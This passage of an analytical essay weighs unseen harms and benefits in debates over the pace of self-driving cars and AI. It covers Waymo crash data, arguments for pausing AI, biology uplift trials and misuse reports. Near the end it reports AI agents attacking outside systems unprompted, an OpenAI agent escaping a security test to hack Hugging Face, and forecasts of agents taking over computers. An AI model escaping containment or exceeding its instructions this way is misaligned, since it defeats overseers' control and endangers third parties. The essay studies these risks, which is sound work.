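The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the narrative of every driverless crash that companies had reported to the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. Because companies report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each crash. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human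 drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

The exception was Austin, where Waymo did worse than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had barely begun driving there by 2024, and its own figures for Austin, now based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The institute's study is not fully independent of Waymo. Because no law makes companies publish their mileage, it relies on Waymo's figures, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo staff on *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for such research. But insurers pay for crashes and have little reason to favor a carmaker, and the researchers made their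 own judgments about police reports.

These results also weaken one argument for the early option in the RAND model. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars would improve fastest if ordinary people drove them in large numbers. Waymo used a small fleet and became several times safer than the average driver without selling a mediocre car to the public. Its caution still left nearly all Americans with human drivers, while tens of thousands of people a year were dying in crashes.

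### Freeways and recalls

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that several cars had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

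Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% figure shouldn't be used as evidence against California's decision. Human drivers crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a driverless car has less room to improve on them, and its mistakes happen at higher speeds. The incident at the closure was a near miss, and the state responded to the specific fault it revealed. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm the restriction does. The harm might be small, because passengers can still take a slower route in the same car, or larger if many of them drive themselves instead.

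### Blame for crashes caused by machines

Public reaction has ended driverless programmes. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that were each enough to shut down a company's programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman in 2023 after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The crash was only part of Cruise's trouble, because California regulators also accused the company of withholding video of the dragging.

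Experiments suggest that people judge such crashes more harshly. In five experiments published in 2019, Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu described crashes to 1,267 participants, changing only whether a person or a computer was driving. Participants thought the crash was more serious when the car drove itself, even when another road user had caused it. In 2021 Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed driverless cars more than human drivers for the same mistake, including in situations they thought were harder for the car.

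Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied crashes in which a driverless car had done nothing wrong. Across three experiments with 5,377 participants, people held the car's maker more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. The unusual vehicle drew their attention, and they imagined how it might have avoided the crash, as norm theory would predict. This means people readily imagine cases in which the machine saves someone, but perhaps not cases in which a human driver would have hit someone the machine avoided.

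People do not always judge the machine more harshly. In a 2020 study by Awad and others, a human and a computer shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the computer less than the human. The legal outcome of the Uber crash was similar. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver, who should have been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. All these experiments used invented crashes, and none shows how long the anger lasts or whether a record like Waymo's would soften it. In another survey by Liu and colleagues, people in the Chinese city of Tianjin wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, and Waymo's figures put its cars at 5.6 times as safe for injury crashes.

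### Why crashes can be counted and meltdowns cannot

Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. A city's drivers cover that distance many times a day, so a company can learn within months whether its cars do better. Human drivers on the same roads also provide a ready-made comparison group. The German economists had to simulate their comparison group, but they could check the simulation against how power plants actually ran. They had no such check for accident risk, because Germany would most likely have gone 21 years without a nuclear accident whether the reactors stayed open or closed.

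A single car can also hurt only a few people, so California could let the cars drive, count the injuries, and bar them from freeways when something went wrong. The injuries were far fewer than those a city already accepts from human drivers. No government would measure the rate of nuclear meltdowns by letting them happen. This advantage is limited, however, because Waymo's cars run the same software. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a bad update could give thousands of cars the same fault at once. Several Waymo cars did enter the same closed freeway. The crashes in the 271-million-mile record were small and mostly unrelated, so the record is weak evidence of how often a shared fault will occur or how many people it could hurt.

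## How arguments for slower and for faster AI use unseen outcomes

There is much less to observe in the dispute over how fast companies should develop the most capable AI systems than in Waymo's crash record. People who want faster development talk about patients who will die before AI finds them a cure, while those who want slower development talk about a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

Both sides use these unseen outcomes in three ways. They may point out a real loss that nobody can see, as economists did with the deaths from German coal smoke. They may treat a guess as a certainty. Or they may choose a default that makes their opponents look like the ones who are acting and so have to justify themselves.

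### Deaths from late cures

In an October 2023 manifesto arguing for faster AI development, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths an unbuilt AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). Delay probably does cause harm, because people die of diseases that better science would cure. But Andreessen presents a likely loss as certain, and by calling it murder he treats the arrival of AI as the default, so that anyone who slows it becomes a killer.

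A reply the next day, also in Fortune (2023), asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. 404 Media accused him of fighting a strawman. A fair answer to the first question is that a rule against training larger general models would slow medical research too if those models came to do much of it. The second is harder for Andreessen to answer because he counted only the deaths that slowing AI would cause.

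A more careful version of the argument had appeared that spring. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest public model. A week later Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole replied in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that a pause might delay or forfeit medical advances. They were right to say "might", because nobody has yet received those benefits. They had served on a commission that heard Cleveland Clinic researchers describe AI that detects strokes and cancers early.

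Other opponents of a pause argue that a ten-year delay in medical discovery could contribute to the early deaths of about a billion people alive today. That figure is an upper limit. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths even if AI would otherwise have abolished death on the day the pause began. Annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages, so a ten-year delay in the middle of the century might bring the total closer to a billion.

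An estimate would need the same kind of factors as Wardell's claim about practolol. Suppose AI would lead to treatments for a tenth of the deaths in a given year, researchers would have found half of those treatments without it, and the other half would reach half of the patients who needed them. A year's delay would then lead to about 1.5 million deaths, which is a fortieth of the upper limit but more than the number of people who die on the world's roads in a year. Wardell was writing about an existing drug, whereas these three fractions are invented and nobody can measure them yet.

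Nobody can say that delay has killed a particular number of people. It is also unclear which delay Andreessen's accusation would cover, since the laboratories ignored the 2023 letter and never paused. Nobody can refute the accusation either, because there are no trial results for cures that were never developed.

People harmed by a late cure can sometimes be identified, but only once the cure exists. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years later. His father's case is clearer than Abigail Burroughs's, because nobody knows whether the drug she sought would have helped. His death is a good reason to want medicine to move quickly, but it doesn't show how many lives AI would save, or how soon.

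In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) accepts that advanced AI will save lives but still wants companies to stop developing more powerful general systems. He argues that specialized models, such as those in self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can provide the benefits without the danger. If he is right, a ban on more powerful general systems would prevent few cures. But specialized models work best on problems that scientists have already defined and for which they have plenty of data. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he is presumably counting on systems that can also do the rest of a researcher's job.

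### Whether a pause would ever end

The benefits lost to a pause in AI development depend heavily on how long it lasts. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong, a website where people have debated AI risk for years, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause might be permanent. wolajacy attributes progress in AI to better computer chips, which improve slowly and steadily, and to a huge rise in investment, which depends on momentum and is hard to regain once investors take fright. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies."

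The worry about funding is plausible, but it is a reason to expect a long delay more than a permanent loss. Chips would keep improving during an AI winter, by wolajacy's own account, and experiments that only giant companies can afford today would become cheap. The slogan also depends on the choice of default. Everyone alive today will die without superintelligence, as people always have. wolajacy counts those deaths as a result of a pause, which makes ordinary mortality look like something cautious people did.

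An earlier essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, offers better evidence that a pause could become permanent. Governments banned human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift those bans. Germany's closed nuclear reactors are another example. But in 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of this work resumed within about two years under new safety rules. Many scientists badly wanted to resume it, whereas few people wanted cloned babies. Far more people want AI than wanted either technology, which makes a permanent ban less likely.

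In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks the danger of never restarting AI after a pause is low. She compares people who worry about it to a person on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. She reasons that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, nobody will forget about it. She also calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" next to those of under-regulation.

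Her claim about the stakes depends on her claim about restarting. Suppose AI would have abolished death at once, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, and leave out future generations. A one-year delay then leads to 60 million deaths among about 8 billion people, so it is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A fifty-year delay would have to lower it by nearly 38 points. Short delays are therefore easy to justify for anyone who takes the danger seriously, but a pause that lasted two generations could do a great deal of harm.

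Grace expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI by accident, which she regards as a minor drawback. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker worries that stopping could also increase the danger. He argues that AI companies can take expensive precautions only while they have a lead. If the leaders stopped on their own, he writes, less advanced companies would catch up and companies would take bigger risks. Caution would have caused this harm, but that would be hard to see because an accident at a trailing company would look like that company's fault alone. Decker presents this outcome as certain, though it would depend on what investors and governments did in the meantime.

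Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a plan that addresses some of these worries. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to seek an international agreement with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. But stating in advance what would end a pause makes it less likely to continue by default.

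### Evidence that may come too late

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim precision. The figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

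Waiting for proof makes no sense if the proof would be the catastrophe itself, and Irving's argument is strongest on this point. But it also means that nobody can use the absence of a disaster to show that he is wrong. Russell Alexander's question to the swine flu panel applies here, and Irving's readers could reasonably ask him which findings short of a disaster would raise or lower his estimate. His 50% is a weak summary of ignorance, since someone who divided the same possibilities into three would get a third. But Irving doesn't need a figure that high, because on the calculation above, a risk of a few per cent would justify a short pause that removed most of it.

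Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, are much more confident. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction." They argue that AI abilities will not stop at the human level, that systems beyond that level will very probably pursue goals, that the goals will very probably be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. If these four steps were each 80% likely and independent, the conclusion would be only 41% likely. It would be more likely if the evidence for one step also supported the others, so the disagreement is largely about how confident anyone can be in each step.

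In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside companies' computer systems without instructions to do so, and hurt nobody. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, presents these attacks as support for the book's warning. *Why I'm Scared About AI* (jefftk, 2026) argues that the attacks matter much more for what they revealed about the agents and their careless developers than for the damage, which is a sensible way to treat a near miss.

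The attacks support a warning of danger much better than a forecast of extinction. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely. On the more alarming view, such attacks were practically certain to happen, while on the milder view they had a 50% chance. The attacks should shift that person's odds to two to one in favour of the more alarming view. That is a substantial change, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the milder view is right.

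Sceptics have also relied too heavily on the absence of observed events. In November 2025, El Louadi (2025) objected in *Humanity in the Age of AI* to the standard argument that AI will improve itself, become superintelligent and turn out to have lethal aims, on the grounds that the required events had not been observed. Less than ten months later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already speeding up the field. El Louadi may still be right about the later steps, but the lack of evidence in 2025 was a poor guide to developments the following year.

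Forecasts with dates are easier to test. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. But if companies slow down and no such attack has happened by September 2027, Amodei's supporters can credit the slowdown and his critics can say there was never any danger. Testers would learn more by checking whether the agents could take over computers on a sealed network.

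### Cars, canyons and aeroplanes

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. In this analogy, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, while Häggström thinks the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after Anthropic announced a waiting period that he estimates would gain humanity less than three months.

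The driver loses nothing by stopping the car, because nobody on board needs to reach a hospital and no other cars are driving towards the same canyon. A driver with a dying passenger might reasonably creep forward, and if other drivers were close behind, stopping might not keep anyone from going over the edge. Häggström thinks that anybody who may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. But one company's stop delays the outcome only if other companies don't take its place, a condition Decker disputes.

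jefftk also uses a canyon, but with an aeroplane. AI companies have strapped everyone into a plane that is still under construction and speeding towards the rim. They might finish in time to fly, but jefftk wants them to brake and build it with care. This comparison is fairer, because the plane could take its passengers somewhere worth going. Opponents of a pause have their own favourite, which is that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Everybody knows how electricity turned out, so the comparison settles the argument in advance, just as a comparison with thalidomide would settle it the other way.

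The default in the car analogy is to be parked, and in the electricity analogy it is for the technology to spread. Campaigners on both sides also choose a default when they write about policy. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Ralston wants clear evidence of safety before anyone lets AI rapidly improve itself. Both would make developers prove their case, whereas Orrell and his co-authors recommended dealing with "actual, rather than anticipated" problems, which leaves the burden of proof with regulators.

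Neither slower nor faster AI use is the right default for every kind of harm. Dealing with problems as they arise works only when people can survive the harm and reverse the decision. A single rule for all AI will therefore be wrong for some systems, because AI includes both diagnostic tools that doctors can switch off and systems that might resist being switched off.

### A right to undiscovered cures

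Some defenders of slowing AI deny that it would harm patients. They say nobody has a right to a cure that scientists haven't discovered. A patient can sue a factory whose fumes caused their cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or an agency that turned down the grant. On this view, the disease kills the patient, and the people who slowed AI only failed to help.

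Opponents of a slowdown answer that forbidding research is very different from retiring from it. A gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient if the patient dies, and they see a government that stops willing researchers in the same way. Defenders of a slowdown reply that force can't be what makes the difference, because a surgeon who chooses to walk out halfway through an operation also harms the patient. They say that what matters in both cases is that the particular patient already had a claim to the operation. The D.C. Circuit took a stricter view when it ruled against the Abigail Alliance, finding no constitutional right to the drugs Burroughs had wanted even though they already existed.

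The objection gives some reason to reject the word "murder", but it does little to change the count of lives. A government choosing between two policies should count people who die because a cure came late as well as people killed by a bad drug. People who favour speed also shouldn't want rights to decide the question, because nearly everybody accepts a right not to be killed by someone else's experiment, while very few accept a right to inventions that nobody has made. If rights take priority, they count more heavily against risking everyone's life than against delaying a cure.

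Another reply, which doesn't rely on rights, is that a delay harms patients on balance only if development would not have endangered them in some other way. People who call a pause lethal often assume that the risk from AI is low, and some say so openly. The argument about rights therefore matters less than it seems to, because the two sides would still disagree about the risk if they settled it.

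### What an uneventful record proves

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends Anthropic's strategy of building the most capable models while trying to show that a company can do so carefully. He admits to many mistakes but thinks that "our track record validates the overall strategy." If he meant that the absence of a disaster proves the safety work succeeded, his September essay would contradict him, because he wrote there that the models of 2023 could not carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Even a reckless company could not have caused a catastrophe with them, so a clean record from those years is no evidence of care.

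The earlier formula for an uneventful outcome gives the same answer. When a model is too weak to do great damage, the chance of an uneventful outcome is 1 whether or not the technology is dangerous in the long run, so a is 1 and the probability of danger does not change. The record becomes evidence about the danger only when models are capable enough for carelessness to have visible effects.

Amodei seems to mean something narrower, that Anthropic gave up revenue and parts of its lead for safety and changed how other companies behave. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is some evidence of influence, although it comes from the person whose strategy is in question. He also concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole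 field. Anthropic has reduced the risk only if its influence outweighs that acceleration, and nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic.

His better point is that critics picture developers rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, when the chance depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, whether to slow down and how to use the time have to be decided together, because a delay that nobody uses well would lead to deaths without preventing a disaster.

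### The 2023 pause in hindsight

Amodei applies that test to the 2023 letter and thinks a pause "made little sense" then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that trying to reduce the dangers of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more from current models.

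His reason is better than the observation that nothing terrible happened in 2023. Relying on that observation would be outcome bias, but anyone could have asked at the time what the six months were for. The six months could have been used for more than research, though. Amodei says that slowing down now would also give the public more time to decide how it wants to use AI, and people could have started on that with the models of 2023. They probably would not have, since they had more than three years without a pause and Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of possible legislation in November 2026.

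Some people defend the letter as practice. They argue that nobody can halt an industry exactly when it becomes dangerous, and that a government that has paused AI once will find it easier to do so again. Others feared that the letter would discredit the idea of a pause, because if campaigners demanded one before every new model and nothing bad followed, the public would have stopped listening by the time it mattered. Events since then have been a small test of that fear. The letter failed and companies released much stronger models without a catastrophe, yet in September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. The failed demand did not discredit the idea among these executives, although the public may feel differently.

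Critics of the letter sometimes make incompatible arguments about the pause. If companies had kept buying chips during it and trained larger models as soon as it ended, they would have made up some of the lost time, so the pause would have done less for safety but also less harm to patients. Someone who thinks for this reason that six months would have made no difference to safety can't also argue that the pause would have killed large numbers of people, unless it would have become much longer.

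### Who profits

Critics of Amodei's September essay pointed out that he has a great deal of money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026), who has worked on general AI for decades, attributes the call for a slowdown to self-deception.

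People who argue for faster AI can also have a financial stake in it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Decker's post against stopping opened with an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring, though he promised that his views were independent of it. If a financial stake were enough to dismiss an argument, most of the arguments in this debate would have to be dismissed.

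A writer's stake matters most when readers have to take the writer's word. Readers can check the arithmetic of a delay or the logic of the fog comparison themselves, but much of the evidence for Amodei's warning about what agents may be able to do within a year is inside the companies. His warning would be more convincing if he gave something up by making it. Amodei says that his company has given up revenue, but he also writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage, so he would give up little by supporting one.

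Distrust also causes unseen harm. In the earlier example based on Gailmard and Patty's model, voters who suspected a politician of profiting from prevention rejected prevention they needed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make a similar point about AI in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They suspect that the companies' leaders may be backing a slowdown for self-serving reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

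Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Karpf doubts that this would work without government enforcement. He predicts that evaluators on ordinary salaries would end up applying for jobs at the company, and that evaluators on industry salaries would depend on its funders. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Banks also have inspectors working alongside their staff, but the government requires it and can fine a bank that obstructs them.

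## What can be measured about harms prevented and benefits forgone with AI

Researchers have tested some of the claims in the dispute about AI's pace. They have run randomised trials of AI tools with patients and students, and other trials of whether a chatbot would help an amateur do something dangerous. The results cover only a small part of what the two sides argue about, and some quickly became outdated.

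### A late start for AI in breast screening

The best evidence that AI helps doctors find disease in images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. They also had 44% less reading to do, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

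*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports how many cancers screening missed that were then found within about two years. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

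These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of adopting the software late. If a health service that screens a million women a year adopts it a year late, its radiologists will miss about 1,400 cancers that they would have found with it. About 210 more women will develop an interval cancer, though the trial's 95% range runs from about 620 more to 320 fewer. The effect of missing the other 1,200 or so cancers is less clear. Radiologists may find some of them at the next screening, by which time a few will have spread. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused any trouble, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks finding the extra cancers is a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm.

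Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but this doesn't show whether the extra cancers were harmful. It would have risen even if all of them had been harmless, because every cancer caught counts toward it (6.4/(6.4 + 1.55)). A better test would be whether fewer cancers turn up in the AI group at the next screening. The results also don't include deaths from breast cancer, so they measure the harm of delay only in late diagnoses.

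Waiting for the trial to finish delayed any benefit from the software. The first women joined in April 2021, and the last finished their follow-up in December 2025. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, screening had already detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. A health service that acted on that result would have helped women sooner, but it would not have known whether the software was missing the most dangerous tumours.

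This is a careful measurement of a forgone benefit from AI, but it is weak evidence of what would be lost by pausing work on the most powerful general models, because the Swedish software is the kind of specialised tool that Ralston would still allow.

### Gains that shrink before they reach anyone

The benefit that people expect to forgo by refusing a technology can turn out to be a harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some of 2,379 American undergraduates an AI tutor built into their courses. Students with the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the same course, and took much less part in online coursework. The estimate across all courses was smaller and less certain. A university that had refused the tutor would have looked backward, and it could not have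 shown that it was right without a trial.

AI has clearly raised software output, but the size of the increase depends on which stage of the work one measures. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents) wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (bundles of saved changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps grew in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

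Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code before anyone merges it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, so more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. At that elasticity, if the two count equally in a single stage and people work no more than before, doubling the supply of code would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

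Someone who used the 180% figure to estimate the releases lost to a slowdown would therefore overstate the loss sixfold. Similarly, if AI proposes ten times as many drugs but hospitals can run only slightly more trials, patients will get only slightly more drugs. But the bottleneck can change. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete alone and by 30% with all three tools, and later tools may take over more of the reviewing. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only by ratings and downloads. It is observational, though the matching and several checks make it fairly convincing.

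### Trials of help with dangerous work

Researchers can also test how much a model would help someone who wanted to do harm. They call the gain from using AI "uplift", a word that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies to beneficial gains as well as harmful ones. The harm that a safeguard on a model prevents in a year is roughly

A × (q₁ − q₀) × b × D

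where A is the number of people who attempt a certain kind of attack, q₁ is the chance that one succeeds with the model's help, and q₀ is the chance without it. The share whom the safeguard stops from getting equally good help, there or elsewhere, is b, and D is the average damage of a success. A trial can estimate q₁ − q₀, or at least a stand-in for it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of virology-related tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were too few successes to rule out a large effect.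 The 95% range includes a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate, to about 17%. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

AI seems to help much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The researchers randomised only some of the participants. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that b was low in 2025.

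The gap between the two results could mean that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another reason. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat trial might find more uplift. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. It proposes running such trials about twice a year, but only for models whose release a company can reverse. If a later trial finds a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

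Results also differ between hazards. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested a model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks before its release. Experts graded plans by non-experts without knowing which of them had used the model, and the study confirmed a material improvement from the model only in the radiological area. The results informed decisions about safeguards. This is one of the few cases where a company measured a danger before anyone was hurt, although the experts graded plans rather than attacks.

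Nobody can run a trial of the last step, from skill to disaster, so estimates of that step rest on judgment. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people, including experts and forecasters with strong records, to predict the laboratory trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would finish. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. It was 0.7% on the condition that a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

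If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, a rise in its annual probability from 0.3% to 0.7% means 400 more expected deaths a year. If it killed as many people as COVID-19, the increase would be more than a hundred times larger. A better trial would improve the estimate of uplift but would not narrow that range.

### What banned accounts leave out

AI companies regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Under the company's scoring system, 33% of the accounts were medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. The increase could also mean that skilled attackers, who were already dangerous,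 were slower to take up AI. The 832 accounts may not resemble the rest, because Anthropic included only those it knew enough about to analyse.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. That is the right quantity to measure, but the report's case studies have no comparison group. One describes a spying operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group that was breaking into government networks long before it had AI chatbots. Without Claude, Anthropic's model, the group would presumably still have attacked some of the same targets, but more slowly. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not typical.

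A ban may also just send the attacker elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different AI models at different points in an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after a previous disruption. If a company bans 1,000 attackers, of whom 900 would have failed anyway and 80 switch to another model and succeed, the bans have prevented 20 attacks. The company would report 1,000 bans whether they had prevented 20 attacks, 100 or none. It cannot follow the people it removes, and it has an interest in looking vigilant.

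### An agent that escaped, and a model that was held back

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a closed security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident for that reason, because more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could have done catastrophic damage. OpenAI had every reason to play the incident down, but called it a "warning shot", according to Muncaster's (2026) Infosecurity Magazine article, *OpenAI*.

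One incident that does little damage is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Those who find it reassuring point out that people attack computer systems every day, that defenders usually contain the damage, and that the damage was small again here. But suppose we are unsure whether one such incident in a hundred ends in catastrophe or none does. A harmless incident is 99% likely if the first is true and certain if the second is, so it hardly changes the odds between them. A hundred harmless incidents in a row would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that is only 37% if the first is true, but by then the agents would be much more capable than those in the early incidents.

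As in the near-miss experiments, a reader's reaction will depend on whether the description stresses the escape or the luck. How worrying the incident is depends on what limited the damage. If it was the agents' lack of skill, that protection will disappear as models improve, and Amodei is right. If defenders would also have stopped much stronger agents, the incident is reassuring. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. To calculate a rate from them, as Waymo does with crashes, researchers would need to know how long the agents had been running and how many incidents went unreported.

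An earlier case shows that the absence of visible harm may not settle whether a precaution was needed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others thought the delay had given people time to study the risks and had set a good example.

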